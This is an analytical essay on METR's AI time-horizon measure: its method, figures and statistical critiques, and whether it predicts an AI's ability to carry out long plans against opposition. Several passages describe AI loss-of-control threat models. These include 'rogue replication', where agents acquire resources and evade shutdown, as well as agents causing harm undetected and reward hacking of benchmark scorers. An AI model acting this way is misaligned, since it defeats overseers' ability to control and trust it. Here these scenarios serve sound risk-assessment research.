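# Do benchmark time horizons measure an AI's capacity for long plans in an open world with opponents?

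## What is a time horizon, and why is it used to judge whether an AI could carry out a hostile plan?

A time horizon measures how long a task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, where a task's length is the time a skilled person needs for it. An AI with a 50% time horizon of one hour should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, introduced the measure in March 2025. Analysts of AI risk soon began using it to judge how close AI has come to carrying out long plans against the wishes of the people around it. However, the tasks used to measure time horizons are mostly tidy pieces of software work, and they lack the opponents who would try to make a hostile plan fail.

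### What the number measures

Suppose an office has a file of customer records in an awkward format, and a data analyst needs about an hour to write a program that converts it. Give an AI that job and many others of about the same length. If it gets roughly half of them right, its 50% time horizon is about one hour, even if it spent only ten minutes on each. (METR reads the figure off a curve that it fits to results on tasks of all lengths.)

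The AI here is an agent, meaning a language model with software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. In the simplest setup used for multi-step tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the model writes one command, the software runs it and returns the output, and this repeats until the model submits an answer or uses up its budget.

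Human time is how long a skilled person takes to do the same task. For most tasks, METR times professionals it hires in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average. For the rest, it relies on estimates. David Rein, a co-author of the METR paper, told Filan (2026), in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, that timing random passers-by would not be very informative, since they don't do these jobs. An engineer who already knows the project, though, would often finish far sooner than an outsider. On its page of current figures, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer.

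METR computes a horizon on a fixed collection of tasks called its task suite. The original suite had 170 tasks, and METR (2026) enlarged it to 228, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more. One of the shortest tasks is to identify which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run about thirty times faster. Each task is self-contained, and code scores the result.

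A long task also has to be a single piece of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could divide them up. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Such debugging is somewhat closer to what we ordinarily mean by carrying out a plan.

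An eight-hour horizon means that an AI can replace eight hours of serial human labour at a 50% success rate, not that it can work independently for eight hours. METR (2026), a January note by one of the paper's main authors, puts this confusion first in a list of misreadings. When agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people, and an agent that runs for a week and then fails has not lengthened its horizon. The 50% rate also doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance on every task of the stated length, since a given agent always succeeds on some of those tasks and always fails on others.

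It is also unclear what a very long horizon would mean. According to the same note, a three-year horizon could mean that the AI can replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole project alone. The suite has no tasks with back-and-forth between the agent and a human, so there is no right answer. The meaning is even less clear if the other people involved are trying to stop the project.

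### Where the idea came from

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on when AI might transform the world uses a quantity called the "effective horizon length" of a training problem. This is the amount of data, measured in subjective seconds, that a model must process before one can tell, with a given confidence, whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. It grows when feedback is sparse or noisy, and when the consequences of an action take a long time to play out. It therefore helps estimate how much computation training takes, but doesn't measure how long a task the trained model can do.

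*Beyond The Last Horizon*, by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, takes up Cotra's definition and offers an explanation of why long tasks might be hard for AI. It points out that developers cannot have a model in a data centre practise founding a company, leading a political campaign or fighting a war a billion times. All three tasks take a long time and involve other people who want a different outcome.

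In 2023, Richard Ngo proposed "t-AGI", which applied the idea to performance instead of training. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the range of cognitive work that people can.) Ngo compared AI with human experts given a limited time, t, for each task. A one-month AGI would outperform most knowledgeable people who had a month of working hours. Kwa and colleagues report the argument that such a system would necessarily exceed human performance at founding startups, writing large software applications and making scientific discoveries.

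METR made Ngo's idea measurable by replacing "most cognitive tasks" with a fixed suite of tasks and "beating most experts" with a success rate. Both changes narrow the claim. Kwa and colleagues forecast when AI will reach a one-month horizon on software tasks, which they distinguish from Ngo's one-month AGI. But they add that AI performance in different areas has tended to move together in the past, so an AI with a one-month software horizon might be quite capable in general. This is the simplest argument for transfer, the extent to which success on one kind of task predicts success on another.

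Filan objected to Rein that tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation take about the same time for people who know how, yet the equation seems harder. Rein replied that METR wants to factor expertise out. Models were already answering olympiad questions that very few people can answer, while failing at errands slightly harder than booking a flight. With expertise set aside, Rein suggested, length may track something like the number of actions a task requires, and so come closer to measuring agency in general, though Rein called this speculative. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, in which METR announced the metric, relies on a similar observation that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step.

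### Why risk analysts took it up

If stringing actions together was the bottleneck, it was presumably also what kept AI from carrying out a harmful plan. The choice of software tasks pointed the same way. Rein gave Filan three reasons for it, and the first was that the dangers METR worries about most depend on skill in software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research. (The others were that developers concentrate on these fields, and that results in them are easier to score.)

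Kwa and colleagues then extended their trend line to a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours. They chose a month partly because of Ngo's argument and partly because new employees begin to be useful after about that long, so an AI with such a horizon might be able to learn a job. They could not rule out that a system capable of one-month tasks, even at 50% reliability, would transform society, "potentially including the ability for catastrophic harm". Here they only leave the possibility open, and do not argue that a month is the length at which catastrophe becomes feasible.

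In a November 2025 risk assessment, METR measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and projected how far OpenAI's models might get in the next six months if progress was at the fast end of the trend. The projection was 13 hours and 25 minutes, and METR thought most reasonable projections would stay below 20 hours. It then compared that level with two developments that it regards as precursors of an AI takeover. One is AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold. The other is "rogue replication", in which AI systems acquire and keep the resources to run independently of people, and evade attempts to shut them down. METR judged both unlikely within the six months. For rogue replication, it gave a reason that the horizon does not capture: an agent hiding from the police or from fraud investigators would need to carry out much more complex operations, far more robustly, than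 one working undisturbed.

Inferring low risk from a short time horizon requires a weaker assumption than inferring high risk from a long one. METR made the low-risk argument, which assumes only that agents do no better on messy tasks with opponents than on tidy tasks. METR did treat benchmark results as a rough upper bound on real-world ability. The high-risk argument has to assume that the ability measured on benchmarks carries over to the real world. The low-risk argument is now harder to make in its old form. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its suite cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so METR could not reliably tell whether a model had passed a 20-hour ceiling.

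Ability is only part of what makes a hostile plan likely to succeed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* sorts its evidence into means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether the attempts could succeed given the safeguards). A time horizon is evidence about means. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* therefore proposes to study separately whether a developer's own agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them.

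### A plan that others resist

The plans at issue are open-world plans with opponents. They take place in the real world, where steps are unclear and some facts are hidden, and other agents notice and resist them. A harmless example is a hostile takeover in business. Suppose the managers of one manufacturer, Alder, want to buy another, Birch, and Birch's directors refuse. Alder's managers can still offer to buy shares directly from Birch's shareholders, or persuade those shareholders to vote the directors out.

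Much of this work has unclear subgoals. "Win over the shareholders" is a sensible step in the plan, but no program can check whether it is complete. Alder's managers also have to act without seeing all the facts that matter, a condition known as partial observability. They don't know the lowest price Birch's largest shareholder would accept or what liabilities the accounts leave out, and Birch's directors may have good reasons not to tell them.

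A plan may also include irreversible steps, which remove options that were available before. Once Alder announces its bid, Birch's share price will probably jump, and Alder can no longer buy quietly at the old price. If a failed bid would also leave Alder without money or willing lenders, the takeover is a one-attempt plan, meaning that nobody can undo a failure or try again. Such a plan needs high reliability throughout. Its success depends on the failure rate per unit of time (the hazard rate), which is the chance of failing in the next stretch of the task given success so far. A 50% horizon might therefore be of little use to Alder, even if it would be impressive for an agent that can try again.

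Finally, the opponents adapt. Birch's directors might look for a friendlier buyer, go to court, or dilute Alder's stake by letting every other shareholder buy new shares at a discount. Their choice depends on what Alder has just done, so Alder's managers cannot settle the plan in advance.

Kwa and colleagues note that no task in the METR suite involves dealing with other autonomous agents, very few punish a single mistake, and the environment typically stays as it is until the agent acts on it. The nearest thing to an opponent in their original data is a group of five tasks in which the agent writes code that has to withstand an adversary. They also rated most of their longer tasks for messiness by counting how many each had of 16 features that distinguish real tasks from tidy benchmark tasks.

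A more basic difficulty is that human time may not be well defined for such a plan. The time a skilled team needs to take over Birch depends on how hard and how cleverly Birch's directors fight. METR confirmed that every task in the original suite was possible by having a person complete it at least once, but a first-rate team can work on a takeover for a year and lose. Timing only the teams that succeed would partly measure how weak their opponents were.

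### The inference as a chain

To get from a benchmark figure to a claim about hostile plans, one has to accept something like the following:

1. An agent succeeds, at a stated rate, on suite tasks up to a certain human length.
2. It will therefore do about as well on ordinary software work of that length.
3. It will therefore do about as well on messy work in general.
4. It will therefore do about as well on plans of that length that other agents resist.

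Different evidence bears on each move. Trials on real code, judged by working programmers, test the move from the benchmark suite to ordinary software work. For the move to messy work in general, we can look at how success varies with messiness, how time horizons compare across fields, and how agents do on paid remote work. Evidence on the last move, to plans that opponents resist, comes from games, negotiations, simulated cyberattacks and real incidents, and from arguments about single attempts and unpredictable surroundings. All of this concerns construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability people take it to measure.

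If opposition always made a plan as hard as an unopposed one ten times as long, the time horizon divided by ten would still be a good guide to whether an AI could carry out a hostile plan. At METR's original estimate of one doubling every seven months, a factor of ten is a little over three doublings, so the correction would shift the forecast date by only about two years. METR makes the same point about a tenfold measurement error.

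But it is unclear how large the correction should be even for software. One forecaster at the AI Futures Project, asked what horizon an AI would need to match the best human coders, gave a range of up to 1,200 years. The forecaster was unsure how well METR's tasks represent real work, and accepted that a horizon of centuries on them might correspond to a few months in real work. For opposed plans there may be no fixed correction, because the difficulty depends on the opponent. For example, Birch can defend itself with the same improved agent that Alder hires to run its bid.

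## How is a time horizon computed, and where do the figures stand?

Any correction for opponents would start from the time horizon METR publishes, so it matters how METR calculates it and how accurate it is. The method is simple, but recent horizons depend on a few dozen long tasks, and METR has estimated rather than measured how long most of those take humans.

### From task results to a horizon

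People and agents generally get the same instructions and tools, and a scoring program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. When several people succeed at a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times (the nth root of the product of n times). If three engineers finish a task in one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours. The ordinary average is two hours and twenty minutes, because the slow attempt raises it more than it raises the geometric mean.

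In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's public data. They report that humans usually made about four attempts at each task, and that for 29% of the tasks METR had no usable human times and relied on a value supplied by an expert.

Each agent then attempts each task several times, currently six. A program scores the attempts, so an agent can sometimes pass by exploiting a flaw in that program instead of doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for it. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change their scores.

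Now let p be the probability that an agent completes a task, and t the task's human time in minutes. METR assumes that

log(p/(1−p)) = a − b·log₂(t)

The ratio p/(1−p) is the odds of success, so an 80% chance means odds of 4, or four successes for every failure. In the formula, each doubling of a task's length lowers the logarithm of the odds by the same amount, b, whether the task grows from one minute to two or from ten hours to twenty. The number a reflects how capable the agent is overall. METR chooses the a and b that make the agent's actual passes and failures most likely.

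Suppose this gives a = 4.85 and b = 0.693 for some agent. At a 50% success rate the odds are 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so log₂(t) = 4.85/0.693 = 7. The 50% horizon is 2⁷ = 128 minutes, a little over two hours. At 80% the odds are 4, whose natural logarithm is 1.386, so log₂(t) = (4.85 − 1.386)/0.693 = 5, and the 80% horizon is 2⁵ = 32 minutes. With this b, each doubling of task length halves the odds, so the agent should complete one in five tasks of 512 minutes. If b were 0.4 and the 50% horizon stayed the same, the 80% horizon would drop below 12 minutes.

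The 50% and 80% horizons are both read from one curve with only two adjustable numbers, which can have odd effects. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a test in which METR changed every failure by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success. This made the model's record strictly better, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. The formula gives failure on a very easy task almost no probability, so a few such failures flatten the whole curve, and for a strong agent a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

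A mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 worked the same way. Its fitting procedure had penalized steep curves, which made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

Two more steps account for similarities between tasks. The suite's tasks fall into about 80 families, and METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones. To get error bars, METR draws a random sample of families (allowing repeats), then of tasks within them, then of attempts, and fits the curve again. It repeats this many times and publishes the middle 95% of the resulting horizons as the interval. The interval therefore reflects chance variation in which tasks METR included, but not errors in the human times.

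### The task suites

METR introduced the Time Horizon 1.1 suite in January 2026. Its 228 tasks consist of 66 very short software tasks (SWAA), 157 tasks from a broader collection called HCAST, and five machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench. No task takes a person more than about 30 hours.

When METR enlarged its original suite, it added 73 tasks, dropped 15 and revised 53. The dropped and revised tasks generally had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring programs or loopholes that made cheating easy. The suite now has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR has timed people successfully on only five of them.

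A model's time horizon depends on the task suite used to measure it, even when the same people build both suites with the same aims. When METR changed its suite, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though the models themselves had not changed. METR also switched to different software for running the tests, but most of the change in horizons came from the tasks and from chance. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which is to be expected without a strict rule for which tasks to include.

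The suite then began to run out of tasks too hard for the best models. METR responded on November 20, 2026, with an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. It also adds more open-ended tasks, some of which require judgment that a program can't score.

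### Where the figures stand

Horizons from before the November update are now mostly of historical interest, but they show how fast horizons have grown and how the error bars have widened. The first five rows below are METR's January 2026 estimates, made before the correction for steep curves. The last row is the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported in March.

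| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
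| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In January, Cotra had forecast that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance that it would be below about 15. Opus 4.6 came out weeks later and got halfway to 24 hours, and Cotra, who by then worked at METR, concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative. The model solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks in the data that should take a person more than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. When a model can do most of the hardest tasks, the data give little indication of where its success rate would fall to half, so the upper end of the interval rises sharply.

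The last model METR added to this version of the plot was an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, on May 8, 2026. METR attached its warning about measurements above 16 hours the same day. The page does not cover all of the strongest models, because METR lacks the capacity to test every release. As of that date, the page had no figures for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

The growth rate depends on the period. METR's original figure of seven months per doubling covers 2019 to 2025. Counting only models released since 2023, METR put the doubling time on the new suite at 131 days, or a little over four months (95% interval 107 to 161 days), compared with 165 days on the old suite. For models released since 2024 it was 89 days, though this is based on even fewer models. Newsroom America also reports a doubling every four months, and says that in the November update some capabilities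 are still improving exponentially. The full title of the update by Kinniment and colleagues describes these capabilities as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure".

If time horizons double every 131 days, a tenfold correction for opponents would delay a forecast by about 14 months instead of two years. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is more than twelve times the lower end, so the statistical uncertainty about a current model's horizon on tidy tasks can be as large as the correction for opponents.

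The choice of curve also adds uncertainty. METR tried about ten other reasonable ways of relating success to task length. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizons differed by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizons by a factor of about 2. Most alternatives lowered the 50% horizon and raised the 80% horizon. METR found that the estimates generally stayed inside the published interval, and it considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any choice in the analysis.

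### Criticisms of the human times and the number of tasks

Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, published in Transformer, opens by describing how researchers, engineers and executives share screenshots of the plot on social media, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Thomas Kwa, who wrote METR's January note on misreadings of the time horizon, partly agreed. Kwa still believes the core results but thinks many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't fully support. The note also discusses most of the specific complaints about method.

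One complaint is that METR discards failed human attempts. If two engineers finish a task in three hours and two others give up after six, METR records three hours, which probably makes the task look shorter than it is. Kwa replies that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty, and that treating a failure after X hours as evidence that the task takes longer than X would increase the measured lengths. So METR's convention understates AI ability, if anything. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, later re-ran METR's analysis with the failed attempts included, and horizons rose by 28–47%.

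Horizons also depend on which people are timed. METR's contractors are skilled, but Kwa concedes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster, which would shorten every task and every horizon. Kwa thinks METR's choices were reasonable and that making them consistently mattered most. Different conventions could shift horizons by a factor of more than 1.25. Using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would by itself raise the averages by about 25%. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's contractors as a group were too fast or too slow by as much as individuals typically differ from one another.

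Some tasks have few human times or none, so their recorded lengths are uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. These errors matter more for long tasks. Some tasks rank among the longest only because their recorded times are too high, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than recorded. One rough correction would cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

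Kwa argues that errors large enough to make individual figures unreliable can leave the trend intact. In the original paper's tests, adding random noise to the human times had minimal impact. The tasks also span a factor of about 10,000 in length, so even an error that grows with task length would barely change the doubling time. For example, if METR recorded its longest tasks as twice their true length, only one of about thirteen doublings would be spurious. But Kwa also reports a colleague's worry that this argument is weaker for short periods. The longer tasks mostly lack timed attempts, and if METR has consistently misjudged their lengths, it may also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

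ErnestScribbler's results support the same conclusion, since the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, which could change the doubling time. The public data weren't enough to check for this bias, so ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data needed.

The small number of tasks is a harder problem. In the LessWrong thread *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, one participant pointed out that only 14 tasks were one to four hours long, the range in which progress happened during 2025. Many of the two-to-four-hour tasks concerned cybersecurity. A developer that trained its model on cybersecurity contests and machine-learning code could therefore raise the model's horizon, perhaps unintentionally, while improving it much less at other work.

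Repeating attempts does not make up for the shortage of tasks, because a sixth attempt at a task adds much less information than a first attempt at a new one. Nguyen and Fithian found that when an agent tried the same task several times, all its attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases. The figure would have been about 60% if the attempts had been independent, with the success rates that the standard curve predicts.

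A handful of tasks can change a model's measured horizon by hours. When METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, whereas most models' horizons moved by 5–10%. Almost all of the drop came from the RE-Bench problems. On one of them, the previous Opus model had failed every time and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR believes the scores are legitimate, since the model also does unusually well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere.

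Kwa mostly concedes the point about the number of tasks. METR put quality ahead of quantity, and about 170 tasks were enough at first, but by January the lack of longer tasks was becoming a problem. Kwa also acknowledges that training may inflate the figures, because developers can train models on anything a program can grade. To build gradable tasks that don't overstate real-world ability, METR would have to make more realistic training environments than the AI companies do, which is hard.

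So the evidence supports the growth rate much better than the level. The growth rate is enough to tell whether AI is advancing quickly, but we need the level to judge whether an existing agent could carry out a particular plan.

### Equal multiples of time are not equal gains

Horizon plots usually have a logarithmic scale, so a rise from 3 to 30 minutes looks as large as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian used METR's results for 26 AIs on the 228 tasks to test whether the two gains are alike.

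Nguyen and Fithian used item-response theory, a method from educational testing. Examiners who know only which pupils answered which questions correctly can use it to estimate each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian likewise estimated an ability for each AI and a difficulty for each task, with the log-odds of success depending on the gap between them. In METR's formula, difficulty for AIs rises in a straight line, by the same amount with each doubling of human time. Nguyen and Fithian instead allowed a flexible curve, shared by all 26 AIs, whose only restriction was that it could never fall as human time rose.

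The curve was close to a straight line over most of its length but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, a task that takes a person ten times as long is hardly any harder for an AI, so an agent whose horizon goes from 3 to 30 minutes has improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

To check that the flexible curve was not just fitting noise, they repeatedly set aside about a fifth of the task families, fitted their models to the rest, and predicted the results they had set aside. Both models beat the straight-line version on all twelve measures of accuracy, although for most individual AIs the difference was too small to be sure of. The gains came mainly from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of which date from the GPT-4 period. The curves nearly coincide for the strongest AIs, so the flat stretch changes how we should read the early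 part of METR's plot more than it changes recent figures. The researchers do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimate ability scores that do not directly use the conversion back into human time. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and visibly better than their own corrected horizons do. One possible interpretation is that METR's straight line measures AIs' general ability on the suite and expresses it in hours. The horizons would then be useful for tracking progress, but there would be less reason to take the hours literally, for instance by matching a 12-hour horizon to a hostile plan that would take 12 hours.

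Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that AI capability has no good vertical axis at all. To say that a model was a big leap, or that progress is exponential, we need an interval scale, on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, just as one more degree Celsius always means the same increase in temperature. According to Lewis, every existing measure of AI captures something related to capability but not identical to it, so equal steps on the measure can correspond to very unequal steps in capability. Benchmarks can usually rank models, but they can't measure how much better one is than another. Lewis notes that for an ability such as making scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero would be transformative, and raising it further would matter far less.

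This objection applies to human time too. Hours are equal units of human labour, but in Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch they don't match equal steps in what AIs can do. Their own difficulty scale wouldn't satisfy Lewis either, because it measures the odds of success on one collection of software tasks, which is again only related to capability.

How much this matters depends on the claim. A forecast that some AI will reach a one-month horizon on METR's tasks by a given date is about the measured quantity itself, so it depends only on the trend continuing. But nobody has an interval scale for takeover ability, which we would need in order to say that an AI with twice the horizon is twice as close to carrying out a hostile takeover.

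The conversion curve covers tasks of up to about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why it should stay straight for longer ones. It could flatten again, so that horizons jump from days to months with little real improvement, or steepen, so that horizons stall while AI keeps getting better. Alder's bid for Birch would take months, so even if Birch's directors didn't resist, it would fall outside the range that the 228 tasks cover.

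## What happens when the tasks are messy?

Alder's bid differs from METR's tasks in much more than length. In 2025, when the best models had horizons of one to two hours, METR tried to measure how much such differences matter. Kwa and colleagues reported messiness ratings for the roughly 100 HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. Two contractors and one researcher gave each task one point for each messy feature it had, from a list of 16.

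### The 16 messiness factors

The table shortens METR's definition of each factor and applies it to Alder's bid. The first rows cover how people set and judge the work, the next cover the consequences of mistakes and the surroundings, and the last cover what the agent has to learn or build. METR did not group the factors this way, and the judgments about the bid reflect only one plausible reading of its definitions.

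| Factor | A task gets a point if | Alder's bid for Birch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real-life source | it is a complete real job that nobody has simplified | Yes |
| Not purely automatic scoring | a program alone does not decide the score | Depends: a program can count shares, but can't judge whether Alder overpaid |
| Implicit generalizability | an answer could meet the stated conditions and still be useless, and the scoring checks for this | Depends: Alder might win Birch at a ruinous price, but someone has to check |
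| Non-explicit scoring | the instructions leave out part of what counts, so the best course is uncertain | Depends: not if Alder's board sets a maximum price and a deadline |
| No verification provided | the agent has no ready-made way to check its answer as it works | Yes: nothing confirms beforehand that shareholders will sell |
| Limited resource | success depends on careful use of something the agent can't easily replace | Yes: cash and credit |
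| Not easily resettable | the agent can't easily get back to the starting state | Yes: the announcement moves the share price |
| Irreversible mistakes | a weak but qualified person would have more than a 20% chance of doing permanent damage in the first half of the work | Yes: a leak could warn Birch early |
| Dynamic environment | things change even if the agent does nothing | Yes: markets move and rival buyers appear |
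| Difficult counterfactuals | the agent can't easily tell whether it caused an effect | Yes: Birch's price may rise because of Alder's buying or for other reasons |
| Suboptimal behaviour exploited | competing agents or programs take advantage of weaknesses | Yes: Birch's directors |
| Real-time coordination | the agent has to work with others in real time, or run several live processes at once | Yes: banks, lawyers and brokers |
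| Information seeking | the agent has to find out things it couldn't know in advance | Yes: the price the largest shareholder would accept |
| Novel situation | an unusual constraint or property causes much of the difficulty | Depends: hostile bids have standard tactics, but Birch may have unusual owners |
| Self-modification | the agent has to change itself or build itself a new tool | No |
| Self-improvement | the agent has to become permanently better at a wide range of tasks | No |

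The bid scores between 10 and 14 for messiness, because four of the points are uncertain. Kwa and colleagues put writing a good research paper at 9 to 15, depending on the details. Their own tasks averaged about 3.2, and none scored above 8.

The score is a simple count, so it gives opposition very little weight. If Birch's directors welcomed the bid, the bid would be sure to lose only the point for competitors who exploit weaknesses. A friendly merger would then score almost as high as a hostile takeover, though the takeover is surely much harder. A high messiness score is therefore a sign that a plan is unlike METR's tasks, but it doesn't measure how much harder resistance makes the plan.

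### Which factors the suite covers

The paper doesn't give the number of tasks with each factor. But METR's tasks rarely change on their own or punish a single mistake, and none involves another autonomous agent. Few HCAST tasks depend on careful use of a limited resource. The main mistake the tasks punish is submitting an answer too early. METR avoided punishing other mistakes partly to save money, since it has to pay a person who blunders halfway through a long task even though the attempt produces no usable completion time.

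Five of the ten definite points for Alder's bid come from harmful mistakes, changing surroundings, other agents and limited resources. METR's tasks presumably get most of their points from other factors, such as a real-life source or the lack of a way to check an answer, so any effect of messiness measured on this suite comes mainly from those factors.

### Messier tasks are harder at a given length

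To separate messiness from length, Kwa and colleagues first predicted models' success rate on each task from the time it takes a human. They then subtracted this prediction from the actual success rate and regressed the difference on the messiness score. The slope was −0.081, so each extra point of messiness went with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than predicted from length alone. For example, if two tasks each take a person two hours, and models succeed 60% of the time at the one that scores 2 for messiness, we would expect them to succeed about 28% of the time at the one that scores 6.

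We can roughly convert this into task length. Five extra points would lower a 50% success rate to about 10%. If each doubling of length halves the odds of success, as in the earlier worked example, making the task nearly ten times as long would cause the same drop. Going from an average METR task to one of the messiest would then have about the same effect as the tenfold correction considered earlier for opponents.

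The same line gives an impossible result for Alder's bid. Its score of 10 is almost seven points above the suite's average, which would lower the success rate by 55 percentage points. A task that models would otherwise complete half the time would then have a success rate of −5%. The true relationship must flatten out somewhere, but we can't tell where from this suite because it has no tasks that score above 8.

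The 8-point estimate could be wrong in either direction. Messier tasks in the suite also tend to be longer, and very few short tasks score high for messiness. Predicting success from length first therefore attributes some of the effect of messiness to length, which makes the slope too shallow. But METR's staff chose factors they thought mattered for model performance and expected to make tasks harder. Kwa and colleagues call the factors "at least somewhat adversarially selected against current models" and acknowledge that this may exaggerate the effect. They also expect corrections based on messiness to work less well for models released long before or after the analysis, which is a reason not to apply the 8-point figure to the models of late 2026.

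Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation left after accounting for task length (R² = 0.251). Different models tended to do unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.40, which suggests that other features of the tasks mattered too. Outside METR's suite, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of computer use, found that perceptual and interactive demands affected success as well as length.

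In transcripts of failed attempts, models often couldn't tell whether their solution was correct unless they had a test or some other easy way to check it, which may be one reason why some messy tasks are hard. Two of the hardest tasks for their length required the agent to guess a hidden function, with an incentive to use few probes for information. Of 32 failures by OpenAI's o1, METR classified half as giving up early, a category that included submitting an answer without checking it.

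But making a task messier does not always make it harder for an AI. In one task, the agent had to find a fact in a folder of documents, and the question began "According to the AR report". METR made a messier version by giving the files and folders meaningless names and telling the agent only that the answer was somewhere in the folder. The time people needed rose from 24 to 53 minutes, yet o1's success rate also rose, from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact phrase "AR report", found nothing because the phrase in the document was "ARA report", and guessed. With no name to search for, it looked more widely and found the right document more often.

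Witkin argued in Transformer that METR should have made its result for messy tasks the headline. No model in the original analysis succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of the tasks, which Witkin considers more realistic. Witkin is right about how the plot should have been presented in 2025, but the success rate is low partly because the messier half also contains more of the long tasks. The figure is also probably out of date, given how many of the longest software tasks Opus 4.6 could solve.

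### Performance on messy tasks improved at a similar pace

All of this concerns the level of performance, or how well agents do on messy tasks compared with tidy tasks of the same length at a given time. The trend is how quickly they improve from one generation of models to the next. Agents can be far worse at messy tasks than at tidy ones and still be improving just as quickly at both.

Kwa and colleagues split the tasks into a tidier and a messier half and compared how success rates changed between 2023 and 2025. On tasks that take a person less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both halves. They found no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks. Because the messier half started from a lower success rate, the equal rise may mean faster progress there, since time horizons depend on the odds of success. For example, a rise from 5% to 45% multiplies the odds by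 about 16, compared with about 7 for a rise from 45% to 85%.

I think this is the best argument for transfer that METR's data offer.

If messiness lowers horizons by a constant factor, it only adds a fixed delay to forecasts, even if agents are currently very bad at messy work. A constant correction for opponents would have the same effect. The argument requires progress on benchmark tasks and real tasks to have the same causes, but the tasks don't have to resemble each other.

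But the messier half is not very messy. All the tasks together average 3.2, so the messier half can average 6.4 at most, even if every task in the tidier half scored zero. That is well below the scores for a research paper or Alder's bid. The comparison is between tidy tasks and slightly less tidy ones, with only about 50 in each half. If real-time coordination or irreversible mistakes held back progress, this comparison probably wouldn't reveal it, because so few tasks involve either.

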